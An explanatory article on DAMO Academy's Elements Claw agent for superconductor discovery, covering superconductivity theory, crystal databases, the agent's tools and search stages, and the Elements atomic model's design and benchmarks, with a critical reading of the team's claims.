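# How Alibaba's Elements Claw agent searches for superconducting materials

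## Superconductors and why they are hard to predict

Elements Claw is an AI agent that searches for superconducting materials. Language models plan the search, and a specialised model of atoms makes the numerical predictions. DAMO Academy, the research institute of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced it on 3 July 2026 together with Renmin University of China and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Can Alibaba’s AI transform superconducting materials discovery?* (Chang, 2026) reported that the academy called it the industry's first agent of this kind and said it had screened 2.4 million stable crystal structures in 28 hours of graphics-processor time. The screening yielded about 68,000 possible superconductors. The team also made four compounds in the laboratory that it described as new superconductors. The highest critical temperature among them was 6.5 K. Press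 accounts differed on the agent's role in finding these four. *阿里达摩院：AI自主发现4种全新超导材料，已获实验验证* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a news report published on the day of the announcement, said the agent found them "autonomously". *阿里达摩院：AI智能体发现4种全新超导材料，已获实验验证* (第一财经, 2026), a bulletin drawn from the academy's public account, said the agent predicted candidates and laboratory work confirmed four.

### Zero resistance, magnetic fields and critical temperature

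Ordinary metals resist an electric current, so the electrons lose energy as they move and the wire warms. In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about 4.2 degrees above absolute zero (4.2 K) and found that its resistance vanished. A current in a closed loop of such a material can flow indefinitely without a power source. The temperature below which a material's resistance vanishes is its critical temperature, or Tc.

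A superconductor also expels magnetic fields from its interior, which is called the Meissner effect. This matters to laboratories because a thin thread of superconducting impurity can carry all the current through a sample and bring the measured resistance to zero, even if the rest of the sample does not superconduct. The expulsion depends on volume, so a magnetic measurement indicates roughly how much of the sample superconducts.

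A superconductor can have several Tc values, because its resistance usually falls over a range of temperatures. Ishii's *MDR SuperCon Datasheet User's Guide Ver 2.0*, the manual for the standard database of measured superconductors, lists separate fields for the top of the fall, its midpoint and the point of zero resistance, and another for Tc from a magnetic measurement. For samples that did not superconduct, a further field gives the lowest temperature tested. A negative result applies only down to that temperature, so a sample that shows no superconductivity down to 2 K may still superconduct at 1 K.

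Magnesium diboride (MgB2) superconducts below about 39 K, and the best cuprates, which are layered compounds of copper and oxygen, below about 150 K. Both figures come from the physics review *Superconductor discovery in the emerging paradigm of Materials Informatics* (Tran, Dam and colleagues, 2025). Some hydrogen-rich compounds reach about 250 K, but only at 100 to 200 gigapascals, roughly one to two million times atmospheric pressure. Liquid nitrogen, a cheap coolant, boils at 77 K. By comparison, 6.5 K is low. The four compounds have transition temperatures close to mercury's, and they matter more as a test of a search method than as materials for power cables.

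### One formula, several crystals

A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in every direction, so describing its smallest repeating block, called the unit cell, is enough to describe the whole crystal. This description, the crystal structure, gives the lengths and directions of the cell's edges and the position and element of each atom inside it. A chemical formula gives only the proportions of the elements, not how they are arranged.

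Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, but their atoms are arranged differently. Chemists call different crystal structures with the same formula polymorphs. Superconductivity depends on how electrons move through a crystal and how its atoms vibrate. Both depend on how the atoms are arranged, so one polymorph may superconduct only at a much lower temperature than another, or not at all. For example, molybdenum nitride (MoN) has one hexagonal form with a measured Tc near 5 K and another with a measured Tc near 14 K.

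Anyone who looks up a formula in a crystal database thus has to ask which crystal the entry describes. *Siamese Foundation Models for Crystal Structure Prediction* (2025) gives the case of a chromium–osmium superconductor, for which two large databases each hold several structures under the same formula. Some of these are close to the most stable arrangement of the atoms, and others are not. Quite small differences can go with a noticeable change in Tc. The same paper describes a zirconium–palladium oxide in which replacing the palladium with rhodium alters the size of the lattice by about 0.5% and raises Tc from 2.73 K to 3.73 K. (Rhodium also brings fewer electrons, so the change in size cannot take all the credit.)

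Real crystals are also often disordered, meaning that a site may hold different elements in different unit cells, or be empty in some of them. Chen, Peng and colleagues report in *Learning Superconductivity from Ordered and Disordered Material Structures* that over half the structures in ICSD, a large database of inorganic crystals, are disordered. This is a particular problem for superconductor research because chemists often raise Tc by doping, which means swapping a small fraction of the atoms for another element. A standard quantum calculation needs a definite atom at each site, and a doped crystal doesn't have one at every site.

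Knowing a material's structure helps predict its critical temperature (Tc). *3DSC* (Sommer, Willa and colleagues, 2022) added approximate three-dimensional structures to data on materials with measured Tc, and found that machine-learning models predicted Tc better with the structures than without them.

### How vibrations pair electrons

Electrons repel one another, but in a conventional superconductor the crystal provides an attraction strong enough to overcome this. *Predictions of superconducting properties from chemical bonding interactions* (2026) gives the usual picture of how this happens. An electron moving through the lattice pulls the positively charged atoms around it slightly out of place. The atoms are heavy and spring back slowly, so they briefly leave a patch of surplus positive charge that attracts a second electron. The two bound electrons form a Cooper pair. Below the critical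 temperature (Tc), the pairs settle into a common quantum state that flows without losing energy. Superconductivity has a critical temperature because heat breaks the pairs apart.

John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published this explanation in 1957, and physicists call it BCS theory after them. It simplifies a good deal by treating the attraction as instantaneous and equally strong for all the electrons that take part. Migdal–Éliashberg theory, which followed a few years later, accounts for the delay between the first electron passing and the lattice responding, and it lets physicists compute Tc for a particular compound. The central quantity is the electron–phonon coupling, written λ, which measures how strongly the electrons interact with the crystal's vibrations. (A phonon is the smallest unit of such a vibration.) Once physicists know λ and the typical vibration frequencies,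 they can estimate Tc with a short formula.

Chemists have also used the vibration picture as a practical guide. Light atoms vibrate fast, fast vibrations favour a high Tc, and hydrogen is the lightest atom. In 2004 the physicist Neil Ashcroft argued on these grounds that hydrogen-rich alloys under pressure might superconduct at high temperatures. The search that followed led to the compounds with a Tc near 250 K.

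### Density functional theory

To compute λ, physicists start with density functional theory (DFT). The exact quantum equations for a solid tie each electron's behaviour to that of every other electron, and no computer can solve them for a realistic material. DFT instead calculates the material's energy from a simpler quantity, the density of electrons at each point in space. The method is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact rule that turns a density into an energy, so every calculation uses an approximate one. The common approximations work well for many ordinary metals and badly for materials in which the electrons strongly obstruct one another's movement. DFT calculations give the energy of a given arrangement of atoms, the forces on those atoms, and electronic properties such as whether the material is a metal or an insulator.

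None of this yet gives a Tc. To calculate one, physicists use an extension of DFT that computes how the electrons respond when the atoms shift slightly. This step takes most of the computing time. Tran and colleagues point out that calculations involving vibrations often require numerical errors orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary DFT does. If guaranteeing that accuracy would take more computing time than a group has, researchers settle for settings they can run. Even ordinary DFT is slow when there are millions of crystals to get through. In a test in *Siamese Foundation Models for Crystal Structure Prediction*, a standard DFT program took about 138 minutes to move the atoms of one slightly disturbed crystal back towards their resting positions.

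### What "no complete theory" means

Chang writes that discovery is slow because scientists "still lack a complete theoretical framework to predict superconductivity". *Tree Models Machine Learning to Identify Liquid Metal based Alloy Superconductor* (2025) uses much the same words. The statement is true, but researchers can still predict Tc to some extent.

Physicists can estimate Tc for conventional superconductors by calculation. They choose a formula, search by computer for its most stable structure, check that the structure would hold together, and compute the coupling, from which they estimate Tc. Tran and colleagues count thousands of such predictions since the 2000s, and dozens of predicted compounds that laboratories later made and tested. These include the hydrogen-rich compounds H3S and LaH10. The calculations have errors and take some inputs from experience instead of first principles,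 but they have led experimenters to superconductors that nobody had made before.

Tran and colleagues estimate that pairing through lattice vibrations accounts for only about one third of known superconductors. The rest are unconventional and include the cuprates, a family of iron-based compounds, heavy-fermion materials and a number of organic crystals. Physicists have proposed dozens of mechanisms for them, but none has won general agreement. In one proposal, fluctuations in the magnetic alignment of the electrons pair the electrons, as lattice vibrations do in a conventional material. Even if physicists agreed on a mechanism, they would still need a method for computing Tc from it. *Accelerating the Search for Superconductors Using Machine Learning* (2025) observes that the existing theories of cuprates and iron-based compounds give no quantitative prediction of Tc.

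The Tc of a cuprate is much harder to calculate than that of a simple metal, partly because the electrons in a cuprate repel one another so strongly. In a simple metal, one can treat each electron as moving through the average field of all the others, then make small corrections. In a cuprate, that average is a poor guide because what one electron does depends on where its neighbours are at that moment. The usual approximations in DFT handle this badly, so they give theorists an unreliable description of the electrons. Theorists also have no agreed account of how the electrons pair.

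Another difficulty is that somebody has to judge whether the compound is conventional before any calculation starts. A program will compute λ and a Tc for a cuprate as readily as for magnesium diboride, but if vibrations don't pair the electrons, that Tc has no bearing on the material.

Physicists can estimate the Tc of a conventional superconductor from its crystal structure using quantum mechanics, though the calculation is demanding. The theory is incomplete in that no method does this for every class of superconductor, and none can reliably predict from a chemical formula alone whether a material superconducts.

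### Rules of thumb and trial and error

Most known superconductors were found without such calculations. Until the end of the twentieth century, experimenters relied on their knowledge of physics and intuition, and they raised the record transition temperature from mercury's 4.2 K to about 150 K. Their best-known rules of thumb came from the physicist Bernd Matthias, who advised colleagues to favor highly symmetric crystals and certain numbers of outer electrons per atom, and to avoid oxygen and magnetism. These rules led to many metallic superconductors, but later discoveries contradicted them: the cuprates contain oxygen, and the iron-based superconductors contain a magnetic element.

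The search for new superconductors is usually laborious. Research & Development World describes researchers who use published crystal structures, valence numbers and their own experience to choose a material, then synthesise one related material after another. The article reports that one team tried to shorten the process by computer, starting with a database of more than 100,000 records on inorganic crystals and picking out about 1,500 groups of candidates whose electronic states it could calculate. Elements Claw belongs to this line of work. Candidates have long been easier to list than to test, and the difficulty is choosing the few worth testing.

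### How many superconductors are known

Chang says that SuperCon, the database described in Ishii's manual, contains about 2,000 known superconducting materials. 赵 (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*, a report in China Science Daily, gives the same figure as the total found over decades. SuperCon actually contains far more materials than that.

Japan's National Institute for Materials Science publishes SuperCon, with a warning that it does not guarantee the quality of the data. Chen and colleagues extracted about 33,000 records from it, each with a chemical formula and a critical temperature. After they removed duplicates and materials that do not superconduct, 11,949 superconductors remained. SuperCon has fields for the common name of a structure and the dimensions of its unit cell, among others, but not for the position of every atom, which an atomic model needs. So Chen and colleagues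 matched their list against 208,425 entries in ICSD by composition, symmetry and cell dimensions, and added hydrogen-rich superconductors from the literature. The resulting database, SuperCon3D, has 1,578 entries with both a measured critical temperature and a crystal structure.

There are therefore roughly 2,000 distinct superconducting crystals with structures clean enough to train a model on, which is not the number of known superconductors. The count also depends on how strict the criteria are. The 1,578 entries include disordered crystals, so a model that accepts only ordered ones has fewer to train on. The 3DSC dataset of Sommer and colleagues accepts approximate structures and has more than 9,000 entries.

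The 68,000 candidates in the announcement are 34 times as many as the baseline of 2,000 known materials, but less than six times as many as the 11,949 compositions from SuperCon. The SuperCon count can overstate the number of distinct compounds, because one compound doped to five different levels can appear five times. But SuperCon's entries are measurements, while nearly all of the 68,000 are predictions that no laboratory has tested.

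## What the agent is made of and how a search runs

Elements Claw helps researchers choose which compounds to make in the laboratory, where its team made eight compositions. Li, Rong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductors Discovery*, the preprint that describes the agent, that materials research now gets stuck on this choice. Earlier AI systems already propose candidates in bulk. GNoME, from Google DeepMind, predicts which of a huge number of hypothetical crystals are stable, and MatterGen designs crystals to have properties that a user asks for. Neither selects the compound a chemist should make next. To do that, a researcher has to settle on a structure, check that it is stable, predict its Tc, judge whether ordinary equipment could produce it, and find out whether anyone has tested it before. The first three steps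 require calculation, and the last two mostly require reading.

In the 29 April 2026 version of their preprint, Li and colleagues complain that existing models work in isolation from one another. They call this difficulty the "decision problem" in a later version and in *ElementsClaw*, the abstract of their 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML. They also distinguish their agent from A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic compounds. They write that A-Lab planned syntheses with early language models that could not call outside software or work with human experts.

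The argument is right about the numbers, since a computer can propose a crystal in minutes at most, while making one takes people and a furnace. But deciding and predicting are less separate than the phrase suggests. The choice is hard largely because the predictions are unreliable. If the predicted Tc were always correct, a chemist could simply start with the highest. At one point in the search, Zr2VRe3, a compound of zirconium, vanadium and rhenium, had the highest predicted Tc of the agent's three top recommendations, and the agent put the probability that it superconducts at 0.986. The team made it, and the sample did not superconduct in bulk. Both numbers were wrong, and better decision-making would have had to allow for those errors.

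### Agents, tools and skills

A language model only produces text, so an agent adds software that carries out the steps the model writes. The model receives a request and writes a step, for example a call to a stability calculator with a particular crystal as input. The software runs the calculator and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes another step. This repeats until the model produces an answer.

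A tool is any program that the model can call in this way. A skill is a stored set of instructions for a recurring task, specifying which tools to run, in what order, and what counts as a pass. Li and colleagues do not always distinguish between the two terms. Their preprint describes their classifier, Elements-C, both as a tool and as a skill that the agent created.

Elements Claw takes its surrounding software, and presumably the "Claw" in its name, from OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025, under another name, as a personal assistant that people instruct through their messaging apps. According to its README file, a non-profit foundation now develops it in the open, and users can configure the language models and add tools, skills and plug-ins. A guide titled *OpenClaw*, on a documentation site about AI agents,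 explains that one program, the Gateway, runs on the user's machine or a server and connects the messaging apps to the assistant. Skills and memory are stored on the machine as plain text files, so adding a skill can be as simple as writing a page of instructions. OpenClaw has nothing specific to crystals, so the team had to supply that part.

### Who does what

Language models plan the search, read papers and call the tools. Models derived from Elements do the numerical work. 赵 gives the Chinese label for this design as 专通融合, roughly "fusing the specialist with the generalist".

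The split makes sense because Elements takes in atomic structures and cannot process text, while language models process text well but are poor at geometry. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare crystals with published descriptions, it sometimes missed a match because the paper described the same crystal using a different unit cell.

| Part | Origin | Job in the search |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Open-source project | Runs the loop between language model and tools |
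| GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Read papers about each candidate |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Gives a second review to materials that GPT-5.4 left unverified |
| Elements-T | Fine-tuned from Elements | Predicts Tc from a structure |
| Elements-C | Fine-tuned from Elements | Scores from 0 to 1 how likely a structure is to superconduct |
| Elements-E | Fine-tuned from Elements | Predicts formation energy, the first step in judging stability |
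| Elements-G | Fine-tuned from Elements | Proposes a crystal structure for a formula |
| pymatgen | Open-source Python library | Compares a candidate's energy with those of competing compounds |
| matminer | Open-source Python library | Turns a formula into a list of numbers describing its elements |

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset for a narrower task. Elements was trained on 125 million molecules and crystals, and each of the four tools is a fine-tuned copy of it.

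Li and colleagues write "GPT-5" in their results and "GPT-5.4" in their methods, apparently for the same reading task. In the methods, they name language models only for the reading and do not say which model plans the search and calls the tools. None of the named models is Alibaba's, though the company builds its own line, Qwen (Fortune, *Alibaba says its latest Qwen AI model beats Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). The team contributed Elements, the four tools made from it, and the prompts and skills that connect them to the language models.

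### The two stored skills

The agent has two main skills for deciding whether a material superconducts. Which one it uses depends on whether the user supplies a crystal structure or only a formula.

Once the agent has a structure, it runs Elements-T to predict Tc and Elements-C to get a confidence score. If the predicted Tc is above 4 K and the confidence is above 0.5, the agent labels the material a high-confidence superconductor.

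Suppose a user supplies the structure of Hf21Re25, a compound of hafnium and rhenium. According to the preprint's supplement, Elements-T returns 6.91 K for this crystal and Elements-C returns 0.986. Both values clear their thresholds, so the agent classifies the compound as a superconductor. The team later made the compound and measured a Tc of about 2.5 K, which confirmed that it superconducts but showed that the predicted temperature was nearly three times too high. An accurate prediction of 2.5 K would have failed the 4 K test, so a material that fails under this rule may still be a superconductor.

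"High-confidence" is also a generous label, since a material can earn it with a score of 0.51, which means the classifier rates it as barely more likely than not to superconduct. Stability isn't part of the rule either. Li and colleagues have the agent compute a formation energy at this point, but the result doesn't affect the label, so a crystal that would decompose into other compounds could still earn it. They assign this calculation to Elements-G, the structure generator. That looks like a mistake, because Elements-E does it everywhere else in the preprint.

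With only a formula, the agent has more to do:

1. Elements-G proposes a crystal structure with that composition.
2. Elements-E predicts the formation energy, which compares the compound with its separate elements. It must be below zero, so that the elements lose energy by combining.
3. The agent works out the energy above hull, which is how much energy per atom the compound could shed by splitting into the most stable competing compounds. It must be below 0.05 electronvolts (eV) per atom.
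4. If the structure passes both checks, Elements-T and Elements-C assess it for superconductivity.

If a user types HfZrRe4, a compound of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium, Elements-G proposes a structure that passes both energy checks. The predicted Tc is above 4 K and the classifier gives a favourable score, so the agent recommends the compound, which is one of the four superconductors in the announcement. If the user instead types HfZrRe, which has the same three elements in equal parts, the predicted energy above hull is more than 0.1 eV per atom, twice the limit, and the agent stops without predicting a Tc.

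An answer to a formula query applies only to the structure that Elements-G proposed. Another polymorph with the same formula may have a very different Tc, as molybdenum nitride shows. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the skill as generating "the corresponding crystal structure", as though each formula had only one.

Generating structures is also much slower than running the other tools. For Zr2VRe3, Li and colleagues report that Elements-G took about five minutes, while the other three tools together took less than two seconds. At that rate, a single Elements-G process would need more than twenty years to work through 2.4 million formulas. The large screen therefore started from crystals whose structures were already in databases.

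### A search in four stages

Li and colleagues divide the search for superconductors into four stages. Both skills depend on Elements-C, which did not exist when the search began, so the agent had to start with Elements-T and the literature. A user gave instructions throughout, and each stage took several rounds of exchange with the agent.

**Stage 1: screen databases and read papers.** The agent starts with about 72,000 crystal structures from the Materials Platform for Data Science (MPDS), a database of crystals from published experiments, and from a smaller collection of crystals with a kagome lattice, a net of triangles that meet at their corners. Elements-T predicts a Tc for each, and the agent keeps the 1,524 above 4 K. It then retrieves papers on each, and GPT-5 judges whether anyone has tested that particular crystal for superconductivity. It also notes whether the material is toxic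 and whether standard equipment could make it. After people check the results, the 1,524 materials comprise 158 known superconductors, 385 known non-superconductors and 981 with no verdict.

Elements-T had predicted a Tc above 4 K for all 1,524, including the 385 that do not superconduct. These false positives outnumber the confirmed superconductors by more than two to one. Relying on Elements-T alone would therefore mean testing many non-superconductors in the laboratory.

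**Stage 2** trains a classifier, Elements-C, on the 158 superconductors and 385 non-superconductors. Elements-T had marked these materials as promising, so Elements-C in effect learns to separate Elements-T's hits from its false alarms.

**Stage 3 narrows the search to a few chemical systems.** A chemical system is a set of elements, such as hafnium, zirconium and rhenium, in any proportions. The stage starts with the 981 materials that have no verdict, and Elements-C marks 314 of them as likely superconductors. The agent uses matminer to describe each formula in numbers, then draws a map on which similar compositions lie close together. Compounds with non-metals such as oxygen and nitrogen dominate one corner of the map, and metallic compounds, many containing zirconium, dominate the opposite corner.

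Zirconium is the most common element in the promising part of the map, with a count of 37, just ahead of boron with 36. The user next asks which element gives the highest average score in combination with zirconium. The scores are Elements-C's raw outputs, where zero corresponds to a confidence of 0.5 and 4.2 to about 0.985. Rhenium comes first, averaging 4.176 over two compounds, followed by sulphur, with 4.098 from a single compound. These margins are a thin basis for choosing a chemical system, although several compounds of rhenium with zirconium or hafnium were already known superconductors, which also favoured rhenium.

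The user then lists a series of filters, and the agent applies them to the 314 in order:

| Filter | Materials left |
|---|---|
| Remove known superconductors and non-superconductors | 273 |
| Remove duplicates of training examples | 246 |
| Remove radioactive and toxic elements | 166 |
| Remove MPDS entries with mismatched formulas | 146 |
| Remove high-temperature and high-pressure forms | 139 |
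| Remove purely theoretical or hard-to-make structures | 139 |
| Remove unstable or non-existent compounds, using the Materials Project database | 53 |

The filter for materials that are hard to make removed nothing. The ban on radioactive and toxic elements and the final check against the Materials Project, a large public database of calculated materials, accounted for most of the reduction. Of the 53 remaining candidates, 14 contain zirconium or rhenium. The three with the highest confidence are Hf21Re25, Zr2VRe3 and Zr21Re25. The search then concentrates on two systems, hafnium–zirconium–rhenium and zirconium–vanadium–rhenium.

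**Stage 4** narrows the two systems to a short list of compounds to make in the laboratory. Some, such as Hf21Re25, come straight from databases. The team passed over its zirconium counterpart, Zr21Re25, because earlier work had found it difficult to make. Another entry, Zr4VRe7, was in the GNoME dataset with one crystal structure, but the agent predicted that a different, hexagonal structure would have lower energy.

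For the hafnium–zirconium–rhenium system, the agent also generates new structures. It works through twelve-atom formulas, of which 55 contain all three elements. It drops those that fail the two stability checks, then those with a predicted Tc of 4 K or less, and uses Elements-C to rank the rest. This leads to HfZrRe4, HfZr3Re8 and Hf3ZrRe8. In each, two-thirds of the atoms are rhenium.

To draw a map of the whole system, Li and colleagues combine the predictions into one number, with each quantity first rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

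score = 0.5 × Tc − 0.25 × formation energy − 0.25 × energy above hull

A compound with poor stability can still score well if its Tc is high, but it is excluded if it fails a stability threshold, however high its Tc.

The best result, the 6.5 K superconductor Zr3ScRe8, came from outside both systems. After the first compounds were found to superconduct, the search widened to all 2.4 million stable crystals, of which 68,000 passed Elements-T and Elements-C. The agent searched these for crystals with the same rhenium-rich hexagonal framework as the earlier superconductors. One of them was Zr3ScRe8, in which scandium replaces some of the zirconium.

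### What "self-evolution" means

Li and colleagues write that the agent achieves "self-evolution", referring to stage 2, in which the agent reads papers to produce labelled examples. These examples turn a copy of Elements into a classifier, which the agent uses as a new tool in the rest of the search. The *ElementsClaw* abstract includes the phrase "self-evolving workflows", and 赵 writes that the agent evolves after finding new clues in the literature. 赵's description is close to what happened if "evolves" means that the agent gains this classifier.

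SuperCon3D records superconductors, but a classifier also needs examples of materials that do not superconduct, with their crystal structures. These examples are scattered across decades of journal papers, and collecting them by hand is tedious. If the same method works for battery materials or catalysts, as the team hopes, researchers in those fields could build a specialised tool without waiting for somebody to compile a database.

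Still, the term suggests much more than one round of fine-tuning. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not change during the search. Li and colleagues do not describe the agent rewriting its own software or redesigning Elements. They do not report retraining Elements-T on the 385 false alarms, or any model on the laboratory results, so the failure of Zr2VRe3 did not change the classifier. They write in their discussion that the agent "continuously forges" new predictive abilities, but they describe only one new tool, made once. People checked every positive example by hand before training. Li and colleagues list the training settings, such as 20 passes through the data, but do not say whether the agent or a person chose them.

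### Agent or script

An ordinary script, a fixed list of commands with no language model choosing the next one, could run much of this search. The two skills are fixed sequences with numerical thresholds. The screen of 2.4 million crystals ran two models and kept whatever passed both, so the figure of 28 processor-hours measures the speed of the Elements tools, not planning. In stage 3, the user specified the filters and their order. Reading papers does need a language model, but a script can send a paper to GPT-5.4 with a fixed prompt, much as the team's reading step does.

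Li and colleagues report no experiment that isolates the agent layer, the software that plans the search and calls the tools. One could test what this layer adds by giving the same tools and prompts to a script and comparing the two shortlists, the share of chosen compounds that turn out to superconduct, or the hours of researchers' time each approach takes. They do test many of the other parts by training versions of Elements with fewer parameters, without the initial training on 125 million structures, and with pieces of the network removed, and by comparing three separate reading runs by GPT-5.4.

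When a compound from the search superconducts, the result supports the combination of Elements, the published papers, the language models and the people typing instructions. The agent layer is useful and may well have saved labour, because a chemist who cannot program can get a map of 981 materials by asking for it in one sentence. But according to the argument from the decision problem, the agent should make better choices as well as quicker ones. To support that argument, the agent would have to choose better than a plain script, or than a chemist who started from the known rhenium superconductors and ranked their relatives by predicted Tc.

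## The Elements model, crystal generation and stability

The numbers used to choose compounds come from Elements, the atomic model that Li and colleagues built, whether a person or an agent makes the choice. For a new formula, all later steps depend on two tools made from the model, Elements-G for the structure and Elements-E for its stability.

### A crystal as a graph

A crystal repeats without end, so no program can list all its atoms. Li and colleagues describe it as a graph in which each point is an atom in the unit cell, the block that repeats. A line joins two atoms if they are within 12 ångströms (Å) of each other, and records the distance and direction from one to the other. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring atoms in a metal are about 3 Å apart. An atom near the edge of the cell has neighbours in the next copy of the cell, so the search for neighbours extends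 to the 26 surrounding copies. In a dense metal, several hundred atoms lie within 12 Å of each atom, but Elements keeps at most 20 of them, so in practice the lines reach only the closer neighbours.

The network attaches a list of numbers to each atom. At first these encode little more than the element and its immediate surroundings, and each of Elements' 12 layers updates them. In each layer, every atom receives a message from each neighbour, calculated from the neighbour's numbers and the line between the two atoms, and some messages get more weight than others. An atom's numbers depend on its neighbours after one layer, and also on its neighbours' neighbours after two. A final component, called a head, turns the numbers into a prediction. The energy head, for example, calculates a contribution from each atom and adds them up.

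### Why rotation must not matter

Turning a crystal on its side changes the coordinates of its atoms but not the crystal itself. Its energy stays the same, and so does its Tc, so a model's predictions of these should stay the same too. Forces are different because they have a direction. If a force on an atom points along the crystal's long edge, it should still point along that edge after the turn. In short:

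- energy(rotated crystal) = energy(crystal)
- forces(rotated crystal) = the same rotation applied to forces(crystal)

Mathematicians call the first property invariance and the second equivariance. The same rules cover reflections, and shifting the whole crystal should change neither energy nor forces. A network without these properties built in can learn them approximately from many rotated copies of each crystal, but this takes data and computing time.

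Li and colleagues started from EquiformerV2, a 2023 network design that satisfies the rules by construction. It describes each atom with groups of numbers, and each group changes in a fixed way under rotation. A single number stays the same, while a group of three turns like an arrow. Groups of five, seven and nine describe finer patterns in the directions around the atom. Elements gives each atom many sets of 25 numbers, with one group of each size in every set.

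Combining these groups is slow. In earlier networks, the work grew as L⁶, where L is the highest degree of detail (4 in Elements). EquiformerV2 first rotates each line between two atoms onto a fixed axis, which simplifies the arithmetic so that the work grows as L³. For L = 4, this reduces the scaling term from 4,096 to 64.

### Changes to the network

Li and colleagues made three main changes to EquiformerV2. One was to add self-loops, which are lines from an atom to its own copies in neighbouring cells. Each atom has three, one along each edge of the cell, so its messages carry the lengths and directions of those edges. Without self-loops, the network has to infer the repeating cell from the other lines.

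The model also has long-range residual connections, which add each atom's starting numbers back in at the last two layers so that information about which element it is does not fade through the network.

The third change concerns the non-linear step that every neural network needs between layers. EquiformerV2 converts the three numbers that describe an arrow into values at points on a sphere, applies the step at each point and converts back. Applying the step directly to the three numbers would break equivariance, because the result would depend on the orientation of the axes. Elements uses a grid of 2 × 2 = 4 points on the sphere instead of the usual 18 × 18 = 324.

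To test each change, Li and colleagues trained small versions of the network with and without it. They mostly report the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between predicted and true values. If a model's predictions of three critical temperatures are off by 1, 2 and 6 K, its mean absolute error is 3 K, whether the predictions are too high or too low. For energies, they divide each gap by the number of atoms.

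| Change | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-loops | Error in removing noise from atom positions | 0.07721 | 0.06865 |
| Self-loops | Error in removing noise from the cell | 0.1412 | 0.1263 |
| Long-range residual connections | Energy error (eV) | 0.02197 | 0.02161 |
| 2 × 2 grid instead of 18 × 18 | Energy error (eV) | 0.02224 | 0.02161 |
| 2 × 2 grid instead of 18 × 18 | Training time (hours) | 11.7 | 9.8 |
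| 2 × 2 grid instead of 18 × 18 | Memory (gigabytes) | 10.9 | 7.4 |

Self-loops reduce both errors by about 11%, a solid gain. The residual connections reduce the energy error by 1.6%. Li and colleagues call this drop "precipitous" in one part of their supplement and "marginal but consistent" in another. The second description is the right one, but even it may overstate the result, because they report one number per variant and no repeat runs. A 12 × 12 grid also gave a larger error (0.02252) than either the finer or the coarser grid, which suggests that differences of a percent or two could be chance.

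The coarse grid saves time and memory, but it should make equivariance inexact, so that rotating a crystal slightly changes the predictions. Four points on a sphere cannot preserve 25 numbers, and by the rule that Li and colleagues cite, an exact conversion would need at least 10 × 10 points. They argue that the coarse grid filters out noise and prevents overfitting, and the energy errors are consistent with that. They do not report how much a prediction changes when the same crystal is rotated, which would be easy to test.

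### 125 million structures

The training collection has 125.21 million structures, of which 106.55 million (85.1%) are crystals and 18.66 million are molecules. Li and colleagues divide it into "stable" and "unstable" structures. The unstable ones make up 92% of the total, and each comes with an energy and the forces on its atoms, calculated with DFT.

All 100.8 million unstable crystals come from OMat24, a dataset from Meta. To build it, Meta's researchers randomly moved the atoms and stretched the cells of crystals at rest. They also simulated atoms moving with heat and recorded the steps by which disturbed crystals settle. The unstable molecules come from two smaller datasets, one of distorted organic molecules and one that follows about 10,000 chemical reactions from start to finish.

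The stable part contains about 5.75 million crystals and 4.16 million molecules. NOMAD, a public archive of calculations, supplies 3.3 million of the crystals. Alexandria, another open database of calculated crystals, supplies 1.4 million, GNoME supplies 0.5 million, and three smaller collections supply the rest. The agent later screened 2.4 million crystals from this part, presumably after duplicates were removed.

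"Stable" has two meanings here. For Alexandria and one of the smaller collections, Li and colleagues kept crystals with an energy above hull of at most 0.08 eV per atom, so these crystals are close to the most stable arrangement of their atoms. For two other collections, they only required the forces on the atoms to be nearly zero. A crystal can meet that condition even if its atoms have a lower-energy arrangement, as diamond does at ordinary pressure, where graphite has lower energy. Some of the "stable" crystals may therefore be much harder to make than the word suggests.

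Li and colleagues tested the data mixture on a small version of Elements. Training on half a million OMat24 crystals alone gave an energy error of 0.02161 eV. Adding molecules and stable crystals reduced it to 0.01900 eV, which they attribute to the variety of the data. But training on one million OMat24 crystals alone reduced it to 0.01825 eV. Since more data of the same kind helped at least as much, variety may not explain the improvement.

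They also fit a curve to the effect of data size and find no sign that the gains are running out. But the three data points in their supplement show a smaller gain from the second doubling of the data. Going from 0.25 to 0.5 million structures cut the error by 42%, while going from 0.5 to 1 million cut it by only 16%.

### Removing noise and predicting forces

Elements learned two tasks at once. One was denoising, which used the stable structures. The training program moves each atom and each edge of the cell by a random amount, and the network has to predict those movements. A network that can do this has learned where atoms in real materials tend to sit.

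For the unstable structures, the network predicts the total energy and the force on every atom. This is closely related to denoising, because the force on a slightly displaced atom usually points back towards its equilibrium position, much as the denoising correction does.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors:

total = 1 × position noise + 1 × cell noise + 5 × energy + 20 × force

Forces get the most weight. They also supply far more information, because a crystal with 20 atoms has one energy but 60 force components.

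The training took 286 hours on 64 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 18,300 GPU-hours, for two passes through the data. For fine-tuning, Li and colleagues replace the last part of the network's head where necessary. For Tc, they also average the atoms' contributions instead of adding them, because a material's Tc, unlike its energy, does not double when two unit cells are counted instead of one.

This first round of training matters more than the size or design of the network. On a standard test of band gaps, the energy gap that separates insulators from metals, Elements had an error of 0.09 eV with this training. A 1-billion-parameter version without it had an error of 0.21 eV, worse than the 0.127 eV of an older network called PotNet.

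### The 22 benchmark tasks

Li and colleagues compared Elements with other models on 22 tasks: two on electron energies in small molecules, four on properties of crystals, fourteen on energies and forces in different kinds of material, and two on structure prediction. The energy and force tasks use the root-mean-square error, which squares the errors before averaging and so gives large ones more weight.

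| Task | Elements | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest filled electron level in molecules (meV) | 10 | 13.4 (GotenNet) |
| Lowest empty electron level in molecules (meV) | 8.9 | 12.2 (GotenNet) |
| Band gap of crystals (eV) | 0.1514 | 0.1559 (coGN) |
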